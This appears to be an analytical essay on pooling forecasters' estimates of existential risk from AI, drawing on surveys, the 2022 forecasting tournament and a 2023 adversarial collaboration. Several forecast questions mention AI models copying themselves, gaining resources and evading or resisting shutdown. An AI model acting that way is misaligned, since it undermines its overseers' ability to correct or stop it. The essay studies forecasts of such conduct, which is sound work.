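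Field found two sets of linked beliefs. People with the first set see AI as a controllable tool. They believe that future AI systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People with the second set see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They believe that advanced systems will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. People with the first set of beliefs tended to want AGI sooner and to know fewer terms from AI safety research.

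These are clusters of *statements*, though, and they don't show that people fall into two groups. The same statements would go together if people's general worry about AI varied continuously from none to extreme, with no gap between the worried and the unworried. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, a threshold at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

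The spread of ratings doesn't suggest a polarized field either. Ratings of the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a mean of 3.13 and a standard deviation of 1.19. The standard deviation would have been 2 if people had split evenly between the two extremes, and 1.41 if they had spread evenly over all five answers. The actual value fits a single cluster around the middle, but it would also fit two groups with mild views on either side of neutral.

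Many respondents also mixed the two outlooks. Although 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements, assuming the same people rated both.

The sample represents the more worried camp least well. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Field warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, but judging from the published percentages, only seven or eight respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.

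Field found that reading a short text about AI risk barely changed anyone's answers, even when the texts were very different, and took this as support for the idea that people hold distinct and coherent worldviews. But a short text might also fail to change people's answers if their views were spread along a continuous scale.

Field's survey measured agreement with statements, not estimates of the probability of doom. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless describes the survey's clusters as two polarized camps, one with low estimates and one with high ones. That is a reasonable guess, but the well-known estimates quoted in the same paper don't fall neatly into two groups. Yann LeCun's is 0%, Geoffrey Hinton's and Paul Christiano's are about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Roman Yampolskiy's are close to 100%.

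Sorting people by their reasons can also produce more than two groups. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, sorts people into four groups by whether they think outside control of AI will be enough. The groups range from "tractable" through "serious" and "severe" to "near-certain". Someone could probably defend three groups or six by drawing the boundaries elsewhere.

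Large surveys often report too little to show whether estimates fall into two camps. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey, which covers thousands of authors at a major machine learning conference, put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Two camps would explain that result, but so would a single bell curve in log odds, centered at 5% with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 19 in the odds.

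People in the tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Views about whether AI systems can be controlled have little bearing on most of the ways a nuclear war could start, so some of the disagreement about AI probably comes from a general tendency to give high or low numbers for disasters. That tendency could easily vary by degree rather than divide people into two camps.

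### Two peaks don't prove two world models

Even if a future survey finds two clear peaks in log odds, the peaks could result from how people came to take the survey or how they chose their numbers.

A survey can show two camps even when moderate views are the most common, because people with strong views may be more likely to respond. If 100 researchers think the risk is negligible, 200 think it is moderate and 100 think it is very high, and 40% of those at either extreme respond but only 10% of the moderates do, the survey gets 40, 20 and 40 answers. Recruiting from two communities has a similar effect. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people treat existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

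People also copy one another's estimates. If most members of a community haven't worked out their own estimate, they may repeat one from someone they respect, and two communities that follow different people will produce two peaks. One tournament participant suspected that others saw the 10% in the background material as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go above it. *The extinction tournament* describes partial deference by its author, who lowered an estimate of AI extinction risk from 33% to 20–25% after reading the tournament's results.

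Rounding can create a large gap between similar estimates. On a form that takes only whole percentages, an estimate of 0.3% becomes 0% and an estimate of 0.7% becomes 1%. If an analyst then replaces the zeros with one in a million, the two recorded estimates differ by four orders of magnitude.

A single peak in the estimates doesn't show that people share one world model, either. Suppose there were five world models, each implying odds ten times higher than the last, with equal numbers of supporters who typically missed their own model's figure by a factor of ten. Their combined answers would form one smooth peak. Different models can also lead to the same number. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, puts the overall risk at 10%. So does someone who is sure that AGI will arrive and gives it a 10% chance of killing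 everyone. A histogram puts these two people in the same place, although they disagree about both how likely AGI is to arrive and how dangerous it would be.

The arithmetic and log-odds pools can also differ widely when estimates don't form camps. If estimates are spread evenly on a log scale from 0.1% to 100%, roughly as the tournament's AI experts' were, averaging the probabilities gives 14.5% and averaging the log-odds gives 3.9%. Choosing between those figures requires knowing why people at 0.1% and 90% disagree, which the shape of the histogram doesn't show.

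## What produces the gap between the camps?

Someone who estimates the risk at 20% and someone who estimates it at 0.12% may hold different world models, or they may just be bad at putting numbers on rare events. There is good evidence for both explanations, and the best evidence for different world models comes from the study that produced those two figures.

### Eight weeks of discussion

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The study ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023 with 22 participants. The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the institute's 2022 tournament, where each had put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for well-argued forecasts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety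 researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected them to give more than 10%. To find them, the institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the project, and then searched more widely.

The institute gave the skeptics background reading on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 changed like this:

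| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The arithmetic pool of all 22 final estimates is therefore 12.1%, down from 14.5% at the start.

Little of this movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to policymakers and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more raised an estimate only to correct a typo.

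The two groups don't seem to have misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end of the project, each could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group used. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, later presented the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

The skeptics' consistency is evidence against explaining the gap by random errors that change with each answer. Suppose everyone were estimating the same value, say 1.7%, with a new random error each time. The institute picked the skeptics because their 2022 answers were low, so most of them would have been people who happened to err low that year. With new errors in 2023, their median should have risen to about 1.7%. It was 0.10%, even though the 2023 question also counted a permanent collapse of civilization.

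Lasting errors would pass this test, though. People may remember last year's answer, or make the same mistake again for the same reason.

The estimates also vary a lot within each camp. The highest final estimate among the skeptics (2%) was close to the lowest in the concerned camp (2.4%). In odds, the highest concerned estimate was about 50 times the lowest, while the highest skeptical estimate was about 20,000 times the lowest. Two world models can't explain that much variation unless there is also substantial error or further disagreement within the camps.

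### What would change their minds?

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's doom estimate. The institute asked forecasters to spend ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. Nearly all would resolve by 2030.

The question that did most to bring the camps together was about METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Will METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down? Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants under the aliases Yael and Blake, the median pair on their measure:

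| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptic) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 31.5% | 15% |
| Doom estimate now | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Doom estimate after a yes | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Doom estimate after a no | 19.4% | 0.196% |

The two are 22.7 percentage points apart. To work out how far apart they should expect to be in 2030, the researchers needed a single chance of a yes, and they got it by pooling the pair's log odds, which gives 22.17%. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. (The figures in the table give about 21.7 points, so the reduction may be closer to 4.5%.)

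A small reduction in the expected gap can simply mean that two people expect similar things by 2030, so the 5% reduction here doesn't show that events before then explain only 5% of the disagreement. Yael's current estimate is the average of the estimates Yael would hold after a yes and after a no, weighted by Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes. The expected gap shrinks only because the pooled chance is lower than Yael's, which makes a fall in Yael's estimate more likely than Yael thinks. If Yael and Blake had agreed on the chance of a yes, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points, however much the answer would change either estimate.

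We learn more from what people say they would believe after a yes. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase but still far below 20%. If AI systems killed people in two separate events, with many more deaths in the second, the median skeptic would go to 1.3%. The skeptics evidently doubt both that AI will become dangerous by 2030 and that dangerous AI would lead to catastrophe by 2100. Both figures come from the hour-long forecasts, but they are still guesses about strange situations, and people may react differently if one actually happens.

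Rosenberg and colleagues add that skeptics can't expect their estimates to rise much. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because that alone would make their current estimate higher than 0.1%. The institute also never asked how people would react to several surprises at once.

For each camp, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would, in 2030, put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median skeptic's own estimate would be 1% if that happened and 0.02% otherwise. The concerned camp's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say they had halved their estimates of doom. The median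 concerned participant's estimate would be 6% if they did and 32% if they didn't, while the median skeptic's estimate would stay the same either way.

The researchers think people probably treat their peers' opinions as information rather than simply conforming. But if the people a camp trusts have made a mistake, the rest of the camp has probably copied it. This is another reason not to count eleven skeptics as eleven independent estimates of the risk.

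### Two views of how the world changes

The camps hardly disagree about whether powerful AI is coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Dividing the doom estimates by these figures gives a risk, if such AI arrives, of roughly 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group, so nearly the whole gap comes from disagreement about what happens after it arrives.

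Rosenberg and colleagues identify four differences:

- how long it will take AI to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would still be hard for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

When the institute asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

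The two camps' forecasts for the next thousand years are much closer together. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being in that time, and the median skeptic gave 30%. The odds differ by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 208 for existential catastrophe by 2100. This suggests that the camps disagree more about how fast things will go wrong than about whether they will.

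But the thousand-year question both allowed more time and counted more outcomes. Some of the gap depends on which outcomes people are asked about, since it narrows when the outcome is broader, even with the deadline kept at 2100. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 32% in the concerned camp and 1% in the other, a factor of 47 in odds. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, who largely shared the concerned camp's views, thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

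The researchers also found differences that go beyond AI. The skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the example of humans, a more intelligent species that wiped out large mammals on most continents when it arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics tended to distrust.

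These do look like rival world models, and random error seems unlikely to produce such consistent reasons. But people can also settle on a number by feel and find reasons afterward. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that factors unrelated to evidence may play a part. Its staff noticed that skeptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, and some early readers wondered whether the concerned camp was more open to new experiences. If personality affects how much someone trusts a long theoretical argument, it could create two stable camps even if neither had better evidence. The institute also recruited these 22 people because they disagreed, while the tournament's wider group looked more like a continuous spread.

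### How much of a small number is noise?

The same institute also produced some of the best evidence for noise. It asked 912 college graduates about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

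The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* (2026), attributes the drop to anchoring, in which people's guesses drift toward a number they have just seen. In one well-known experiment, people who had seen a roulette wheel land on a high number gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The lightning example may have pulled answers down, but a percentage format may also pull them up, since people rarely use percentages below 1% in daily life. As titotal points out, at least one of the two medians must be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

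The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from its result which mattered more. The respondents also weren't experienced forecasters, and superforecasters might be much less affected by such changes. The effect doesn't by itself explain the gap between the camps, because all 22 participants in the collaboration answered the same question. If the wording multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor, both camps would be wrong and just as far apart as before. The wording could explain part of the gap only if it affected one camp more, for instance if skeptics tend to think in "1 in X" terms and concerned people in percentages.

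This noise is also a problem for the log-odds pool. The log-odds pool of the two medians is about 1 in 38,000, while their arithmetic pool is 1%. The log-odds figure would be a sensible estimate if the two formats pushed people equally far in opposite directions, but nobody knows whether they do. Surveying more people in either format would make its median more precise without removing the error the format introduces.

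Small estimates can be fragile even when there is a lot of data behind them. titotal takes a statistical pattern that researchers fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, extends it to the whole human population, and gets a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within 50 years. If the fitted line curved slightly downward beyond the data, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times lower. There is much less data on AI risk, so the difference between one skeptic's 0.1% and another's 0.001% may mean very little, but the log-odds pool still treats it as a hundredfold gap.

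### Errors that go with a camp

Errors also build up when people multiply the probabilities of several steps. titotal's example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver assumed that Trump had to get through six stages with a 50% chance at each, which gives 1.6%. His most likely mistake, according to titotal, was to treat the stages as independent. A candidate who survives one stage is probably stronger than he looked, and so more likely to survive the next. With a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, the answer would have been 16%.

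Mistakes like this needn't cancel out across camps. The skeptics in the collaboration argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Yael countered that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things also have to go right for humanity to survive. Someone who lists six requirements for extinction, gives each a 50% chance and multiplies them will put the risk at 1.6%, while someone who does the same with six requirements for survival will put it at 98.4%. If each camp tends to make its own kind of list, multiplying the steps carelessly will push their estimates apart.

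Each camp may also have other biases. titotal mentions people's tendency to expect the future to resemble the present, which would lower estimates, and AI safety researchers' motive to believe their work is saving humanity, which would raise them. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, is uneasy about estimates as high as 80% by 2070. The reasons include selection effects in the arguments people discover and pass on, problems in how the AI risk community forms its beliefs, and long chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts.

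Someone who thinks neither world model is right can still lack a good case for the log-odds pool. The pool works when the errors are independent, or when the two camps' shared errors happen to be equal and opposite. None of this shows how large the biases are.

### One forecaster, two estimates

Sevilla's rule was to average the log odds of all-things-considered estimates and the probabilities of estimates that each assume a single world model. A reader objected that the distinction isn't sharp, because a person's judgment is a kind of model too. Sevilla tentatively replied that the choice depends on how far people are drawing on different information.

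Liam Robins, a mathematics student who writes about AI policy, has published both kinds of estimate. In 2025 he went through claims that would undercut the case for doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon, and gave each a probability. As he recalls in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), this gave a risk of about 37.5%, which seemed far too high to him. He multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters disagreed with him, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't seem alarmed. The result was 3.38%. (He called these numbers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor should multiply the odds instead of the probability, and that would have given 5.1%. Another version of the 2025 essay, *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, starts from 30.6% and applies the same three factors.)

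Suppose someone wants to pool Robins's estimate with a skeptic's estimate of 0.12%. If both estimates are model-bound, Robins's is 37.5% and the arithmetic mean is 18.8%. If both are all-considered, Robins's is 3.38% and averaging the log-odds gives 0.64%. The first result is 29 times the second, though Robins's beliefs are the same in both cases. Someone who had only one of his two numbers couldn't tell which average to use.

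All-things-considered estimates can also be unstable. Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* presents a recorded debate in which Robins raised his P(doom) from 3% to 8%.

The participants in the 2023 collaboration didn't say which kind of estimate they were giving, but there are some hints. If they had treated the other camp's judgment as strong new evidence, eight weeks of contact should have brought their estimates closer together. None of the concerned participants who explained a lower estimate cited disagreement from careful people as a reason. Either they had already allowed for the disagreement, or they gave it little weight.

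### Can 0.12% be all-considered?

There is a limit to how much doubt a very low estimate can contain. Suppose a skeptic gives weight $w$ to a world model in which the risk is $r$. Even if the risk is zero in every other model, the skeptic's overall estimate $p$ has to be at least $w \times r$, so

$$w \le \frac{p}{r} = \frac{0.12\%}{20\%} = 0.6\%$$

An all-considered estimate of 0.12% therefore leaves at most a 0.6% chance, or 1 in 167, that the concerned camp's 20% is right. The limit depends on how dangerous the other model is:

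| Risk if the other model is right | Largest weight that fits an estimate of 0.12% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.24% |

Under the floor argument, a skeptic who gave the concerned camp even a 5% chance of being right would have to put the overall risk at 1% or more. The lowest final estimate in the collaboration, one in a million, implies at most a 1 in 200,000 chance that the camp is right.

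The concerned camp's median of 20% could already include substantial weight on the skeptics' world model. For example, someone whose own model implies a 50% risk could give the skeptics' model a weight of 60% and still end up at 20%. The skeptics' median of 0.12% leaves little room for the concerned camp's model. If the median skeptic isn't at least 99.4% sure that the concerned camp is wrong, then 0.12% is either a model-bound estimate or a mistake. If it's model-bound, pooling its log odds with anyone else's breaks Sevilla's rule.

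Skeptics can reply that humility inflates estimates of small risks. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high. People can have good reasons to be very confident even if they can't give an exact number. For example, titotal is extremely confident that Vladimir Putin won't slip on a banana peel and die next year.

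This kind of humility also produces too high an estimate of the total risk when people apply it everywhere. Suppose someone hears 100 unrelated stories about the end of the world, each based on a model that implies a 20% risk, and gives each model a 5% chance of being right. Each story then has a 1% chance of coming true, and the chance that at least one does is 63%.

The floor argument therefore shows only how confident a skeptic has to be, not how much weight the concerned camp deserves. Geologists can base a very low estimate for Yellowstone on its past eruptions, but AI has no similar record. Skeptics rely instead on arguments, such as how hard it would be to kill everyone. Eleven well-informed people heard those arguments for eight weeks, and their estimates did not come close to 0.12%. Being 99.4% sure in those circumstances seems hard to justify, though not impossible, since the eleven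 may share the same error.

### The same problem one level up

Now suppose that both estimates really are all-things-considered, and that both people think the risk is 40% if the concerned camp's model is right and 0.1% if the skeptics' model is right. They then disagree only about which model is right. The person at 20% must give the concerned camp's model a weight of 49.9%, and the person at 0.12% must give it 0.05%.

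They could pool those weights first and work out the risk afterward, instead of pooling their doom estimates directly:

| What they pool | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Their doom estimates | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Their weights for the concerned camp's model | 10.1% | 1.0% |

Averaging probabilities gives the same result whether you average the weights on the world models or the final estimates, but averaging log odds doesn't. Anyone who averages log odds therefore has to decide which numbers contain the errors. If people misjudge how plausible the world models are, the errors are in the weights and the combined estimate is 1.0%. If they make errors in the final estimate, it is 1.7%.

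Robins met this problem when he revised his estimate in 2026. His own model now gave 42.2%, not much more than before. He dropped two of his three adjustments and changed how he accounted for the superforecasters, giving their estimate a weight of 60% and his own 40%. The superforecasters had put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 0.88%. Averaging the probabilities with these weights gave 17.4%, five times his earlier estimate. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, he admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%.

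Robins's all-considered estimate is therefore an arithmetic average of probabilities. Applying Sevilla's rule to a group of people like him would mean averaging log odds across people who had each already averaged probabilities. Some of them would also have included the same superforecasters in their averages.

Knowing that the estimates are all-things-considered therefore doesn't settle how to pool them. One person thinks the concerned camp's world model has an even chance of being right, and another gives it 1 chance in 2,000. Either one of them has judged the evidence well and the other badly, or both have misjudged it to some degree. So the choice between rival hypotheses and noisy signals arises for world models just as it did for doom estimates. The probabilities people give to world models are easier to check, however, because these models also have implications for AI that people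 can observe long before 2100.

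## How should new evidence change the pooled estimate?

New evidence about AI can move a pooled estimate by changing what each camp believes or how much weight each camp deserves. A log-odds pool with equal weights responds only to changes in what the camps believe, and people in the 2021 exchange disagreed about whether that is a strength.

### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose everyone agrees that a new finding is three times as likely if doom is coming than if it isn't. You could ask both camps to update their estimates and then pool them, or pool the old estimates and then update the result. A pooling method is externally Bayesian if both orders always give the same number.

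The log-odds pool has this property. The finding adds $\ln 3$ to everyone's log odds, so it adds $\ln 3$ to the average. Writing $\ell_i$ for forecaster $i$'s log odds before the finding,

$$\sum_i w_i(\ell_i + \ln 3) = \ln 3 + \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

The new evidence raises one camp's estimate from 20% to 42.9% and the other's from 0.12% to 0.36%. The log-odds pool of the new estimates is 4.9%, the same result as updating the old pool of 1.7%. With an equally weighted arithmetic average, the order of pooling and updating matters. Averaging the new estimates gives 21.6%, but updating the old average of 10.1% gives 25.1%.

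Sevilla favored the log-odds pool partly because it is externally Bayesian, meaning that the group updates as if it were one person following Bayes' rule. Sevilla cited a 1984 proof by Christian Genest that only weighted averages of the log odds have this property, and noted that only equal weights favor nobody. But Sevilla considered this argument weaker than the accuracy results because the arithmetic pool also has attractive properties.

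The property covers only evidence that everyone has seen and interprets in the same way. If only one of the two camps learns of a finding that multiplies its odds by nine, the equal-weight pool's odds only triple. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove a version for private evidence, but in their setting each observation rules out some possible sequences of coin tosses and doesn't change the relative odds of the rest. When people pool their opinions about the coin's bias, their evidence counts only half as much. If one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and another sees 30 heads in a different 100, geometric pooling gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, though together they saw 100 heads in 200.

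### Evidence about the forecasters

Mennen replied that external Bayesianity is a defect in a method that gives everyone equal weight. If two experts gave different probabilities to something that then happened, you have learned which of them to trust more, and keeping their weights equal ignores that information. Sevilla agreed that evidence about the experts should change their weights, but didn't see where such evidence would come from at the time of pooling. Mennen answered that it comes from the same finding everyone is updating on.

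For rival models, the new weights come from Bayesian model averaging, where $E$ is the evidence:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,P(E \mid M_i)}{\sum_j w_j\,P(E \mid M_j)}$$

If the finding had probability $c$ without doom and $3c$ with it, the concerned camp should have given it probability $(0.2 \times 3 + 0.8)\,c$, or $1.4c$, and the skeptics $1.0024c$. The weights therefore move from 50/50 to 58/42, and the weighted average of the new estimates is 25.1%, the same as updating the old pool gave. So the arithmetic pool handles the evidence correctly too, and the 21.6% came from leaving the weights at 50/50.

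This correction doesn't work for the log-odds pool. With weights of 58/42, the pool gives 7.5%, so a finding that everyone thought should triple the odds multiplies them by 4.7. Anyone using the log-odds pool has to choose between external Bayesianity and using the finding to judge whom to trust.

The methods drift further apart as evidence accumulates. Here each finding is again three times likelier if doom is coming, and the findings are independent given the outcome:

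| Findings so far | Log-odds pool, equal weights | Arithmetic pool, equal weights | Arithmetic pool, updated weights | Concerned camp's updated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 21.6% | 25.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 31.9% | 45.1% | 75.1% | 86% |
| 5 | 80.8% | 60.5% | 96.5% | 97% |

The equal-weight arithmetic pool behaves worst. After five findings, the skeptics have only reached 22.6% and still count for half the average, although the concerned camp gave those findings 38 times the probability that the skeptics did. The other two pools each update like a single person following Bayes' rule, one starting at 1.7% and the other at 10.1%. Their odds stay a factor of 6.5 apart however much shared evidence comes in, so external Bayesianity gives no reason to prefer one starting point to the other.

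Fixed weights make sense if the forecasts are noisy signals of one quantity. If every forecaster triples their odds, each one's error on the log-odds scale stays the same, and the average cancels those errors as well as before. But if one of the models is right, a finding that one model expected more than the other is evidence for that model. Sevilla's argument and Mennen's objection each hold under the reading that their preferred pool already assumes.

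### Evidence that moves only the weights

Suppose the concerned camp gave an event an 80% chance and the skeptics gave it 20%, and the outcome changes neither camp's own doom estimate. If the event happens, the concerned camp's weight becomes 80% and the arithmetic pool rises from 10.1% to 16.0%. If it doesn't, that camp's weight becomes 20% and the pool falls to 4.1%. The equal-weight log-odds pool stays at 1.7% either way.

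Changing the weights can't raise the pooled estimate above the concerned camp's 20%, so good predictions by that camp can at most double it. Bad predictions can reduce it by a much larger factor, toward the other camp's 0.12%.

Events of this kind are easy to find among the questions from the 2023 collaboration. Rosenberg and colleagues published each camp's median chance of a yes, from which the weights follow, starting at 50/50 and listing the concerned camp first:

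| Question, resolving by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Weights after a yes | Weights after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 89/11 | 18/82 |
| At least four peer-reviewed examples show AI models pursuing convergent subgoals | 65% | 14% | 82/18 | 29/71 |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI models can copy themselves, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 96/4 | 43/57 |
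| AI kills people in two events, the second much deadlier | 5% | 0.25% | 95/5 | 49/51 |
| One US party's voters are at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% | 50/50 | 50/50 |

(Convergent subgoals are things like gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which would help with almost any final goal.)

The testing question closely resembles the made-up example. The median concerned participant's doom estimate is 21% whether or not the US requires testing, and the median skeptic's is 0.10% either way. Rosenberg and colleagues list it among six questions with no value of information for the median person in either camp. But it could be one of the most useful questions on the list for someone trying to decide between the camps.

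Whether the result *should* shift the weights depends on why the camps answered as they did. If the concerned camp expected a testing law because it expected AI to become alarming enough to force politicians to act, a yes supports its world model. If its members just follow Washington more closely, a yes shows that they know more about legislation, and the weight on their account of AI should hardly change. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because participants spent only about ten minutes on this question and left brief reasons.

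The numbers are also rough. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the METR question twice with slightly different wording, and the concerned camp's median was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the hour-long one. The updated weights depend even more on the skeptics' 1%. If their world model implied 5%, a yes would move the weights to 83/17 instead of 96/4. Yael and Blake, the median pair, gave 31.5% and 15%, so a yes would move the weights only to 68/32.

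The METR question also does not meet the condition for external Bayesianity, because the camps disagree about what a yes would mean. By their medians, a yes would multiply the skeptics' odds of doom by about nine and the concerned camp's by only 1.1. No single likelihood ratio fits the pooled number, so both camps have to update before their estimates are pooled. On those medians, a yes would raise the arithmetic pool with updated weights from 11.7% to 24.1% and the log-odds pool from 1.8% to 5.5%. A no would lower them to 9.9% and 1.7%.

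People may not even agree on whether an event has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous will imagine a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic will imagine something harmless that technically meets the wording. One skeptic in the collaboration had already reviewed a paper claiming to show convergent subgoals, and a concerned participant complained that the forecast depended so heavily on who was judging that it was essentially meaningless. Any real incident with an AI agent raises the same difficulty. The weights should depend on how probable the incident's actual details were under each model, and a yes-or-no answer omits most of them.

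### How accurate were the tournament's forecasters?

The best published check so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025), which scores participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The paper compares superforecasters, experts answering questions in their own field, well-educated members of the public, and two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend continues.

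Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters did not beat either simple rule, but taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

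On AI, the two groups were further apart. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
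| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results probably all reflect one surprise, which is that language models improved faster than expected across the board. Treating the two groups as rival models and multiplying the four ratios, as if the results were independent, gives 65 to 1 in favor of the experts and would raise their weight from 50% to 98%. Counting the four results as a single observation of typical strength gives a ratio of 2.8 to 1 and raises the experts' weight to 74%.

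The pooled estimate of extinction doesn't change much with either set of weights. The arithmetic pool of the tournament's medians for 2100, 3% and 0.38%, is 1.7% with equal weights, 2.3% with the cautious weights and 3.0% with the extreme ones. Applying either set to the collaboration's camps would be hard to justify, because these results don't measure the accuracy of the concerned camp, which the institute recruited separately.

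The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with median predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In all these cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general belief in rapid change rather than a better understanding of AI.

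Participants' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their beliefs about existential risk. With at most 169 people, the test could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.1, but one that small would account for only 1% of the variation in people's risk estimates. The result gives no reason to give either camp more weight, but it's a weak test of their world models because it covers the participants as a whole, and most of the subjects the institute scored them on have little to do with whether AI systems can be controlled.

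### Why similar forecasts settle so little

Accuracy can separate two models only where their predictions differ. Suppose the concerned camp gives an event a 60% chance and the skeptics give it 50%. If the event happens, the weights move from 50/50 to 55/45 and the arithmetic pool rises from 10.1% to 11.0%. If it doesn't, the weights move to 44/56 and the pool falls to 9.0%. Even if the concerned camp's 60% figures were exactly right, it would typically take more than 100 independent questions like this to reach odds of 10 to 1 in its favor. With forecasts of 80% and 20%, about three questions would be enough.

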